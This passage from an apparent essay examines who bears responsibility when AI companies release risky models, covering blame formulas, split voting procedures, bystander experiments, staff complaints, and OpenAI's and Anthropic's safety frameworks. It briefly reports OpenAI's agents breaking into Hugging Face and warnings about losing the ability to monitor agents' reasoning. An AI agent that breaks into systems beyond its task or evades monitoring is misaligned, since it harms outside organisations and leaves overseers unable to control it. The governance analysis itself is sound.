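For the release, take a reviewer who intends to approve under the three-vote rule. She gives a probability of 0.2 to a 3–2 vote in favour, in which her vote would be decisive, and 0.8 to a 5–0 vote, in which she would score 1/3. Her degree of blame for the release is

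0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1/3 ≈ 0.47.

If she had been certain of a unanimous vote, her degree of blame would have been 0.33. So a reviewer who believes that her colleagues will approve anyway is less to blame, on this measure, than one who thinks the result is in doubt. This is a milder form of the excuse of the analyst who closed the alert, and it reduces the blame but never removes it.

The 0.47 is the reviewer's blame for the release, but the hospital is more interested in the harm. If she thought a released model had a 10 per cent chance of causing an attack of this kind, regardless of how her colleagues voted, her blame for the attack is about 0.047. If she thought there was no chance, her blame is zero.

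This result would favour a reviewer who had not read the test report. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor did not know about the danger, his degree of blame is 0. But a lawyer might argue that he should have known, because the literature documents it well, and should have checked the patient's blood pressure. His blame is high when measured against what he should have known. Similarly, the reviewer's blame rises to about 0.23 if a careful reader of the test report would have put the chance of an attack at 50 per cent.

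The formula works with either set of beliefs, and Chockler and Halpern leave the choice to the court. They also mention a third set, what the person believed after the event, and note that each of the three has been considered relevant under different legal theories. For an investigator, the third is the easiest to collect and the most misleading, since a reviewer who has seen the news about the hospital will find the danger much more obvious than it was in the meeting.

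### What the scores leave out

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the other actions a person could have taken, though they accept that both seem necessary for moral judgement. For example, President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but to decide whether he acted wrongly we would also have to consider his alternatives and their consequences.

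The score also leaves out duty and authority, which matter a great deal inside a company. If the head of security and the head of sales both sit on the panel and both approve, they score 1/3 each, although only one of them had the job of understanding intrusion. A modeller can include the chief executive's ability to overrule the panel, but the score will be the same whether or not she had the right to do so. A reviewer who forges a colleague's signature can score no higher than one who signs honestly for herself.

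*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a later definition of cause that takes account of what is normal or typical, because these expectations are known to affect what people call a cause. This definition partly captures duty, since it is normal for a head of security to read a security report. But someone still has to say what was normal at the company.

These numbers are more useful for comparing voting rules before anything has gone wrong than for deciding how to punish someone afterward, because nobody can precisely measure how likely a reviewer thought a 3–2 vote was. A company that wants each reviewer to feel that her vote counts can see from the table what it gives up when it replaces a veto with a majority vote.

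### Three majorities in favour and nobody in favour

In all these examples, the reviewers vote on the release itself. As the previous section described, a company may instead settle the important questions one at a time over several months. It can then reach a conclusion that every reviewer rejects.

Suppose three reviewers agree that a model should be released only if it has no serious ability to break into networks, its safeguards work, and the company's monitoring would catch misuse. Each reviewer doubts that a different one of these conditions is met.

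| | No serious intrusion ability? | Safeguards work? | Monitoring catches misuse? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewer C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The three reviewers discuss intrusion in June, safeguards in July and monitoring in August, and each condition passes by two votes to one. In September, someone writes a memo stating that the panel found all three conditions met, and the company releases the model. If anyone had asked the reviewers whether to release it, all three would have said no.

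Legal scholars know this as the doctrinal paradox. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, illustrates it with three judges deciding whether a defendant broke a contract. The defendant is liable only if he did the act in question, the contract prohibited it, and the contract was valid. Each judge rejects a different one of these conditions, so each would find him not liable. But under what List calls the premise-based procedure, the court votes on each condition separately and derives its verdict from the results. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the court finds him liable.

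A court can see all three votes together. When votes are months apart, each meeting treats the earlier results as settled, and nobody has a reason to compare them. Closer scrutiny can even make the release look better supported. If five reviewers vote on five conditions and each doubts a different one, every condition passes by four votes to one, even though no reviewer favours the release.

### Whether the company can be responsible when its reviewers are not

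The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group can bear responsibility beyond that of its members, sometimes even when no member is responsible. List uses Pettit's example of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a car ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the operating company extremely sloppy about safety, but nobody was found legally responsible to a degree that matched the harm.

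List warns against concluding that a company must be responsible just because nobody else is and we dislike that result. There may sometimes be less responsibility to assign than we would like. For example, a crowd in a town centre may stampede even though no pedestrian, police officer or official did anything wrong, and then nobody can be held responsible, including the crowd itself.

In his account, an entity must meet three conditions to be fit to be held responsible. It must be an agent that can make moral judgements about its choices and act on them, have the relevant information or reasonable access to it, and have control over its choice. A crowd meets none of these conditions. A company can meet them if it has procedures for raising and answering moral questions, and a release panel is supposed to be such a procedure.

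The case of the three reviewers seems at first to support List and Pettit, because the company appears to have done something wrong that none of the reviewers did. Each reviewer answered every question honestly and opposed the outcome. The company had access to all three doubts and was free to refuse.

The scores complicate this. Each condition passed by a single vote, so each of the six "yes" votes was decisive. If reviewer A had voted against the safeguards in July, that condition would have failed and blocked the release. All three reviewers therefore have degree of responsibility 1 for a release that all three opposed. If there is a shortfall of responsibility here, it is a shortfall of fault rather than of causes, since reviewer A could have stopped the release with her July vote only by saying that she doubted safeguards she trusted.

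She could, however, have asked for a final vote on the release. By the end of August she knew that she would refuse the release and that nobody was going to ask her. If the minutes recorded the votes, she could also see that each of her two colleagues had lost a vote. The others could have asked for a final vote too, and so could whoever chaired the meetings. On Thompson's criteria, they are all responsible for not asking unless they had a good excuse.

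Someone also chose to hold three separate votes instead of one on the release itself, which the same reviewers, with the same opinions, would have rejected 0–3. That choice made the difference between refusal and approval. If the person made it because they expected the panel to reject the release in a direct vote, they are about as responsible as anyone can be. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, regard conclusions about shortfalls in individual responsibility, including Pettit's, as "too quick". The paradox gives some grounds for their suspicion, because it shows that a group's conclusion can differ from every member's opinion, but further argument is needed to show that no member is responsible for that conclusion.

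List's view can accommodate the objection, because he accepts that individuals may be responsible for a group's conduct if they knowingly and voluntarily carried it out, authorised it or designed the organisation. He denies only that their responsibility will always add up to the group's. He also quotes the philosopher Virginia Held, who wrote in 1970 that an organised group is more than a list of its members, because it includes the method by which they decide. That is true, but a company can usually find out who designed its method.

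The objection fails in some cases. People who had no reason to expect this pattern of votes may have sensibly chosen the procedure years earlier so that specialists could concentrate on one question at a time. The minutes may have said only "condition met", without the count. Each reviewer would then know about her own doubt and reasonably assume that it was the only one. The company would have had access to all the information it needed to refuse, but no individual would have had enough to see the problem. List and Pettit's claim is strongest in such cases, but an investigator would have to establish who knew what before applying it.

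List suggests that the law could require powerful organisations in high-stakes settings to show, before receiving a charter or licence, that their procedures make them fit to be held responsible. Thompson sees little practical use in deciding whether a company is a moral agent, since a government can fine it either way, but he also turns to the design of the organisation. Looking for its past designers may only recreate the problem of many hands, because many people shape an organisation over many years and some will have left.

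Thompson therefore proposes appointing overseers to watch how the organisation makes decisions from then on, and to change the process, or recommend changes, when it is faulty. If a release panel had such an overseer, she would be responsible for noticing that three split votes had replaced a decision. If she missed it, everyone would know whom to ask for an explanation. She would have to be independent of the people she oversees and also know a great deal about their work. Thompson concedes that these requirements can conflict, because much of that knowledge comes from friends inside the organisation.

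## What experiments and interviews show about shared responsibility

People who share a decision can tell themselves that someone else will object, or that their own objection would change nothing. Thompson rejects these excuses, while Chockler and Halpern's measure of blame gives them some weight. Since the 1960s, psychologists and economists have used experiments to study whether people act on them.

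### When anyone could raise the alarm

Barleben and O’Mahony, in *Bystander Effect*, trace this research to the murder of Kitty Genovese, whose neighbours supposedly heard her cries for help and did nothing. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, let students overhear what sounded like another student having an epileptic seizure. Each student believed that either nobody else, one other person or four other people were listening out of sight. According to the textbook page *Bystander apathy*, 85 per cent of students responded when they thought they were alone with the victim, compared with 31 per cent when they thought four others were listening.

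Each of those two groups had only 13 students, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But students who thought others were listening also felt less personally responsible, and personality tests mostly didn't predict who would act. A company probably can't solve this problem just by hiring more conscientious analysts.

The victim may have been no worse off with five listeners than with one. If each of five people independently has a 31 per cent chance of responding, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84 per cent. Similarly, five analysts who can all see the hospital alert may together be about as likely to pass it on as one analyst who knows it is her responsibility. The company would then be paying four more people without improving safety, and if nobody acted, it would have to question five people instead of one.

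Later research supports the bystander effect but also shows its limits. In 2011, Fischer and colleagues pooled data from more than 7,000 people and found that the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. In 2020, Philpot and colleagues published a study of security camera footage of 219 public arguments and assaults. Someone stepped in about nine times out of ten, and this was more likely when more bystanders were present. However, an ambiguous alert on a Friday evening is harder to recognise as an emergency than a street fight.

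### When one refusal is not enough

Unlike a bystander who can save a seizure victim by calling for help, one person who objects to a release may achieve nothing. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, studied this kind of choice using real mice. They offered each of 124 people, mostly students, 10 euros to agree to the gassing of a healthy mouse. Anyone who refused got no money, and the mouse lived.

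Another 128 people made the choice in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Everyone who agreed got 10 euros, but if even one person agreed, all eight mice died. (Laboratories had no use for these mice and would have killed them all anyway, which the researchers told participants only afterwards.)

Of the people who decided alone, 46.0 per cent agreed to have a mouse killed, compared with 58.6 per cent of those in groups of eight. This rise of 12.6 percentage points is the evidence that sharing a decision changes behaviour. Every mouse in the group version died, but mostly because the rule spared the mice only if all eight members refused. Even if people in groups had agreed no more often than people alone, all eight would have refused in fewer than 1 per cent of groups (0.54⁸ ≈ 0.007).

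Falk and colleagues explain the rise with a simple model. Let the value of 10 euros be 1, let c be how much a person minds the deaths of the mice on the same scale, and let p be the probability she gives to everyone else refusing. If she takes the money, she ends up with 1 − c. If she refuses, the mice still die with probability 1 − p, so she expects −(1 − p)c. Taking the money is at least as good for her when

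c ≤ 1/p.

A person deciding alone determines the outcome (p = 1), so she refuses if she minds the death more than she wants the money. In a group, if she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other seven will all refuse, she refuses only if she minds the deaths more than ten times as much as she wants the money. The researchers estimate that the median person who reasoned this way would refuse only if she put that chance above about 25 per cent.

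People who thought they were less likely to be decisive were more likely to take the money. But the researchers did not control these beliefs, and someone who wanted 10 euros might have persuaded herself that the mice would die anyway. To check, they asked 87 people with nothing at stake to estimate the chances in a second version of the experiment. Their answers did not differ significantly from the players', so self-deception does not seem to be the main explanation. In the mouse version, about 18 per cent of people who were certain that they couldn't affect the outcome still refused the money.

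In the second version, 481 people chose between keeping 10 euros and giving 15 euros to a charity for children with cancer. In groups of eight, if even one person kept the money, the charity got none of the group's 120 euros. Some groups chose all at once, while in others people chose in turn, knowing what earlier members had done. The researchers then surprised all but 42 participants with a second round.

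| Version | How people decided | Took the money, round 1 | Took the money, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | Alone | 46.0% | Not run |
| Mice | In groups, all at once | 58.6% | Not run |
| Charity | Alone | 39.7% | About the same |
| Charity | In groups, all at once | 58.3% | 70.8% |
| Charity | In groups, in turn | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| Charity | First person in each turn-taking group | 43.3% | 76.7% |

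The groups that took turns most resemble a company in which a model passes from one team to the next. In the first round, about 95 per cent of people took the money if someone before them had already destroyed the donation, but only about a third did if it was still intact. A safeguards engineer who hears that the launch date is public may likewise feel that the outcome is settled, but she would often be wrong, because a company can still postpone a launch.

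In the first round, 17 of the 30 people who went first gave up the money, and only two of their groups kept the donation. In the second round, most people who went first took the money. Falk and colleagues suggest that some had hoped to set an example and were frustrated. An evaluation engineer whose first objection had no effect may likewise keep the next one to herself.

A panel on which any member can block a release reverses the rule of these experiments, because one refusal is enough to stop the release. The experiments are closer to a company where staff can go from one manager to another until someone approves their request. Falk and colleagues give the example of a citizen who wants to bribe an official and needs to find only one who will accept. They also quote Andrew Fastow, who as chief financial officer of Enron helped conceal its losses and later went to prison. He said the company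 would have found another chief financial officer if he had refused, but he did not think this excused him.

The effect may be larger or smaller in a company. The participants were mostly students playing for 10 euros, and in the mouse version they received their earnings in sealed envelopes. Reviewers at an AI company know one another, can argue before they vote, and may have a career or valuable shares to lose. Some of these differences would make it easier to object, and others would make it harder.

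### Handing over the unpleasant choice

An executive can avoid making an unpopular decision by delegating it. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested whether this also shifts the blame. In their experiment, one player could share money equally among four people, choose an unfair division that gave most of it to himself and a deputy, or let the deputy decide. The players who lost out could then punish either of them. They punished the first player less if the deputy had made the unfair choice, and avoiding punishment was a strong motive for delegating.

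The first player could easily guess what the deputy would do, because the deputy also gained from the unfair division. A chief executive who lets the head of product decide whether a model is ready can make a similar guess if that person's bonus depends on the launch. If the release goes wrong, outsiders will probably blame the head of product more than they should. An investigator should therefore find out who delegated the decision and what the delegate stood to gain.

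Letting people choose who acts for them can leave others worse off. In 2010 Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber let people hire agents to divide money on their behalf. The agents competed to be hired, and the recipients ended up with less than when people divided the money themselves. People could stop hiring generous agents, so they didn't have to order anyone to be selfish.

### Defending one's first decision

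The five-stage project showed earlier that a sensible manager may finish something she should never have started. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, tested whether people also continue for a less sensible reason, to justify what they have already done. He had 240 business students play managers making investments. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), which repeats the exercise with language models, describes the design as two investment decisions, where the experimenter varies whether the participant was responsible for the first and whether it turned out well or badly.

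In Staw's experiment, students put the most money into an earlier choice when they had made it themselves and it had gone badly. The experiment became the classic demonstration of escalation of commitment, but attempts to repeat it have had mixed results.

Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, used Staw's combination of personal responsibility and bad news and found no escalation. Some participants cut the funding. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021) also found no escalation among 365 people, because they invested more in the more promising projects. A catalogue of replications, FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists the 2021 attempt as failed and another, by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt in 2022, as mixed. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three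 Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found "partial support" for Staw.

The usual advice is to have someone other than the person who started a project decide whether to continue it. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested this advice in a working organisation and found that the results supported it only under some conditions. If an AI company followed it, the executive who approved a training run would have no vote on the release. This might remove the temptation to defend an old decision, but a newcomer would still face the same costs. For example, anyone who took over the five-stage project after its second stage would be right to finish it.

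A chief executive might also have her reputation to consider. For *Staying the course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) ran three preregistered experiments with 3,888 people in total. Observers thought that decision makers who escalated their commitment were more trustworthy, and entrusted them with 29 per cent more money. If investors and staff react in the same way, she could lose their trust by cancelling a model, even if cancelling it is correct.

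### How people judge a decision afterwards

Investigators also make mistakes, especially when they know the outcome. In 1988 the psychologists Baron and Hershey asked students to judge decisions such as a doctor's choice to perform a heart operation that kills 8 per cent of patients. The students rated the decision more favourably when they read that the patient had survived than when they read that he had died, although the doctor knew the same things in both cases. When asked, most of them agreed that the outcome should not count. Aiyer and colleagues repeated one of these experiments with 692 people in 2023 and found a larger effect.

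Suppose two companies each allow one week for testing and release similar models, and a criminal uses one company's model to attack a hospital. People will tend to judge that company's decision more harshly, even though both took the same risk. The other company may conclude from its good luck that a week is enough.

A bad outcome can still be legitimate evidence, because an investigator usually doesn't know what a company's managers knew, whereas Baron and Hershey's students knew everything relevant that the doctor knew. The attack gives her a reason to look for a warning that somebody ignored. Once she has the dated documents, she could ask other experts to judge the decision from those documents alone, without telling them what happened next.

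People may also blame the wrong party when a human and a machine both fail. Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car that two drivers jointly controlled killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less.

The researchers worried that juries would therefore be too lenient about faults in automated cars. The outcome of the Tempe crash fits this concern, since only the safety driver was convicted, although prosecutors and courts apply legal rules that survey respondents do not. In the hospital case, it is easier to picture the analyst who closed the alert than the engineers who designed a monitoring system that produced hundreds of false alarms a day.

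### What people who build AI told interviewers

Laboratory studies can isolate a single cause, but their participants are rarely AI engineers, so researchers have also asked engineers directly where they think responsibility lies. Orr and Davis (2020) interviewed 21 AI practitioners in Australia. The practitioners accepted limited responsibility themselves, but also placed some on the powerful organisations that set the terms of their work, on the product's users, and on systems that changed in ways the practitioners could not control.

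Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. Many considered the questions in responsible-AI guidelines to be outside their job, ability or power, and assumed that the person before or after them in the supply chain would deal with the possible harms. Widder and Nafus connected these answers to the way software is built. Engineers assemble an AI system from modules that other people have written, and each module is designed so that its user needn't know what is inside.

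An engineer who builds training environments could honestly say that the safeguards team handles misuse, while the safeguards team could say that it has to work with whatever model it gets. This division of labour would be sensible, but neither the engineer nor the team would be responsible for deciding whether to train the model to break into computers at all. The York role model is meant to find such gaps, and interviews are a good way to collect the information for it.

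Interviews are less useful for finding out who actually had power. Interviewees usually want to make a good impression, so an engineer who says she couldn't have changed anything may be describing her position or excusing herself. An interviewer can ask when she last objected to something and what happened, then ask the colleague who received the objection the same question. If their accounts differ, messages from the time may show which is more accurate.

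Both studies also appeared before Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and neither was specifically about frontier developers. Those companies now employ people whose job is to think about harm, which should close some of the gaps but could also make it easier for everyone else to regard safety as another team's job. Much of the more recent evidence about how their staff see responsibility for safety comes from complaints employees have made publicly or to journalists.

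### A week to test GPT-4o

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests of GPT-4o, which the company had released in May. The newspaper's anonymous sources said that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that the team had to fit its tests into one week. The company had sent out invitations to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for employees.

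These accounts are compatible, since a team can complete all the required tests and still have too little time to do them well. The complaint is valuable because it concerns a launch date, a testing period and an invitation, all of which should have left dated records. An investigator could check whether the leaders fixed the launch date before they had any results and whether anyone had the authority to move it. She would not have to decide whether the anonymous sources were generally trustworthy.

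### Three dismissals and two explanations

Employees who use their own names risk more than those who stay anonymous. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI during METR's investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

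Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. The researchers wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

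OpenAI answered on 9 October in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals were connected to raising safety concerns, and said the company had never dismissed anyone for doing so. They also said OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

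Both sides connect the dismissals to the handling of information, but they disagree about the motive. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while raising a justified concern, and a company can enforce a rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. To decide between these explanations, someone would need to see the policy, the messages and the internal investigation, and know how OpenAI treated other staff who shared similar material. OpenAI has not published this evidence and said that a public back-and-forth would not be productive. A court applying whistleblower law might be able to demand it.

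The dismissals may affect other employees whichever explanation is true. In Falk and colleagues' model, the moral choice costs 10 euros. If it costs k times as much, a person refuses only if c is greater than k/p. A researcher who thinks she could lose her job for objecting will therefore stay silent about some serious problems that she would have raised before. If she doesn't know exactly why her former colleagues were dismissed, she may also avoid talking to outside evaluators even when the company would have allowed it. Wang warned that people who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be dismissed next, without learning why.

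### More than two dozen anonymous sources

The following month, Mills (2026) reported on internal debates for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen sources. The sources said many employees of the two companies no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees told Mills they feared executives would put profits before safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

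OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. It also objected to the idea that a model is safe as long as it stays inside the company, which matters because some people in these debates wanted to keep future frontier models for internal deployment only. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the Axios report does not include a response from executives to the specific accusation about profits.

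Two dozen sources can show that the disagreement exists, but not how common each view is. The two companies employ thousands of people, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than their colleagues do. Some of the concern is on the record, however. Anthropic's head of alignment, whose work is to make models behave as intended, wrote publicly in September that development was becoming too fast for the company to keep safe.

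The report has far more sources than the complaint about GPT-4o, but it is less useful for assigning responsibility. The employees' accusation is about what executives might do, and the report does not identify a decision in which an executive rejected a safety team's advice. After the report appeared, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said that Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly. If the employees testified by name, someone could ask them which model they meant and who overruled whom.

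## What AI companies' own rules say about who decides

An executive who releases a model against a safety team's advice may be using authority the company gave her, or she may be breaking its rules. To tell which, an outsider needs to know who held the decision right, meaning the recognised authority to make, block or reverse that decision. The best public evidence is usually the company's safety framework, its published rules on the safeguards and decisions that different dangerous capabilities require.

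Several AI developers, including Google DeepMind and Meta, have their own safety rules. OpenAI's and Anthropic's are especially useful because both companies held models back in 2026, so an outsider can compare the rules with the decisions. When OpenAI applied its Preparedness Framework to its model GPT-6 Astra, the latest published version was version 2, from April 2025. OpenAI added a separate document about legal requirements in May 2026 but said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The table compares version 2 with version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. "Open" marks what the text leaves unsettled.

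| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the evidence? | Staff. Open: which team | Staff experts. Open: which team |
| Who recommends? | Safety Advisory Group | Open: staff comment, but no body has to make a recommendation |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or a person he designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Open: what happens if they disagree |
| Who can block or reverse? | The board can reverse. The advisory group cannot block | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can block in one kind of case. Open: other cases |
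| Who is told? | A board committee. Open: when. Staff can ask for a summary | The board and the Trust, promptly. At least 200 staff see the full report |
| What record is kept? | The group's decision and reasons. Open: the leaders' reasons for rejecting advice | The risk report, comments on it and the decision. Open: reasons for rejecting a comment |
| What is published? | Test results and reasons for major releases, with redactions | A redacted risk report every three to six months |

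### The chain at OpenAI

OpenAI wrote its framework to address severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The hospital attack would fall far short of that. But the rules would still apply to the model in the example if it could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish, because that is one of OpenAI's tests for High capability in cybersecurity.

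Before a release, staff run automated tests on the model, having decided in advance which scores would suggest that it has reached a threshold. They compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a closer look, for example by human experts. The group also has to judge how sound the tests were, so the scores alone do not determine its decision.

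The Capabilities Report must include any observation that should affect how people interpret the results. So the evaluation engineer's note that she had little time and made only ten attempts belongs in it. Her manager would break this rule if he shortened the note to "low cyber risk in preliminary testing", while at a company without the rule he might only be summarising badly.

If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It covers the ways the harm could happen, the measures against each, how well those measures work and what risk remains. The group then makes its recommendation. OpenAI wants any further steps the group proposes to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

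The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. He can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". He appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the last word inside the group. A member who wants to stop a release must therefore persuade the chair and then the chief executive, who will decide whether she serves another year. The group lacks the independence that Thompson's overseer was supposed to have from the people she oversaw.

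The chief executive can delegate the decision, so "leadership approved the release" does not identify who made it. An investigator would need to find out whether he delegated it, and to whom.

The board is above the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. This is accountability in Bovens's sense, provided that the committee learns of a decision in time to change it. The framework sets no deadline for telling the committee.

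The framework also lets OpenAI move the work of gathering evidence from one team to another, because it defines the role of the Safety Advisory Group but not which team must run the tests. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, while OpenAI said the team remained. The framework cannot resolve this dispute, so someone investigating a decision from that summer would need the staff lists and the names on the reports.

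### The chain at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes its main safety document, the Risk Report, every three to six months rather than with each release. The report covers all its public models, and internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A much more capable new model also requires its own analysis. Staff experts draft the Risk Report, and colleagues comment on its weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how it should affect development and release.

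Outsiders can trace a decision to two named posts more easily than to "leadership", because they can usually find out who held each post on a given day. But the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the two, and it does not specify whether the officer reports to the chief executive. If so, the officer's approval may be a weaker check than it appears.

The officer also has many duties. She proposes changes to the policy, approves relevant decisions about training and release, reviews major contracts, receives complaints that someone has broken the policy, and interprets it in doubtful cases. The York researchers would ask whether these duties conflict. If she approved a release and then received a complaint that it broke the policy, she would be investigating her own decision. Anthropic partly deals with this by letting staff complain to someone else, and a complaint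 about the officer can go to a board member.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees separate from the board, normally hear about a Risk Report after the other two have approved it. But they must both give explicit approval when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous.

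This constrains the company, but how much depends on how the company describes its reasons. The policy doesn't say who decides whether marginal risk played a "major role". The chief executive and the officer are best placed to know, and they could avoid the extra approval by putting more weight on another argument. The board might notice, because it also receives the internal comments.

If Anthropic starts using a risky new model internally between two Risk Reports, it must discuss in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still seems reasonable. OpenAI has no such rule. Anthropic's rule is useful, but an account the company writes months later, knowing how things turned out, is weaker evidence than a note written on the day of the decision.

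### Who decided about Astra

Astra is a test of how much an outsider can learn by combining a company's framework with its announcements. In early August 2026, OpenAI's tests of the unreleased model showed large gains in coding and cybersecurity. The company concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capability, and said so the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model has Critical capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a goal.

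OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also paused certain training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, in response to its agents breaking into Hugging Face in July. It held back larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August.

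On 1 September it designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, and announced a limited release. Most users would get a restricted version, while a small group of testers would get access for advanced cybersecurity work.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Who should decide under version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6–7 August | Finding that Critical capability was possible | Safety Advisory Group |
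| 7 August | Pause of work that did not meet the new controls | Chief executive or delegate |
| After the July incident | Two-week pause of certain training | Chief executive or delegate |
| 28 August | Restart of the large training run | Chief executive or delegate. Open: who must advise |
| 1 September | Critical designation | Safety Advisory Group |
| 1 September | Plan for a limited release | Chief executive or delegate, normally after the group's recommendation |

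The right-hand column shows only what the rules imply. OpenAI did not say who decided any of the six steps. The August post lists "OpenAI" as its author, and neither post mentions the Safety Advisory Group.

Several employees spoke publicly about the decisions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, on what the model could do. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes her as saying that people could not proceed with their work until their training runs met the new requirements. A briefing can't show whether she set those requirements or was explaining someone else's decision, so a reader who assumes the speaker made the decision may hold the wrong person responsible.

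Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had also informed the administration of the delay "voluntarily". This does not show that the administration had any right to stop or order the release.

Responsibility for the restart on 28 August is the hardest to assign. A model with Critical capability needs safeguards even during development, but most of the group's duties concern deployments. The group reviews the reports "for each deployment" and judges whether safeguards are sufficient for the "proposed deployment". OpenAI can select a version of a model during training to go through the same process, but the framework doesn't say who selects it. The framework is therefore compatible with either the group reviewing the restart or the chief executive approving it without consulting the group.

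A stricter rule may also have applied. For Critical capability in cybersecurity, version 2 requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. After the two-week pause, OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. Whether this complied depends partly on when the rule began to apply. It applied from 6 August if "cannot rule out" was enough to trigger it, or from 1 September, four days after the large run restarted, if only a formal designation counts.

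OpenAI could reasonably reply that it had written the necessary standard by then, since it says it put new safety and security requirements in place before restarting the run. To check this, an investigator would need the document that set the Critical standard, its date, and the name of whoever approved it. Without these, she can tell that OpenAI slowed down considerably, but not whether it followed the halt rule.

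### Which version was in force

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. A decision made that month has to be judged by the version then in force, even if the next one is better.

The date of the policy matters even more at Anthropic, which published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced it on 24 February 2026 and dropped the general promise to stop if those measures were not in place.

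Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the one that paused may lose its ability to do useful safety research. The company therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that could largely automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for the model's safety, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic can also pause whenever it likes.

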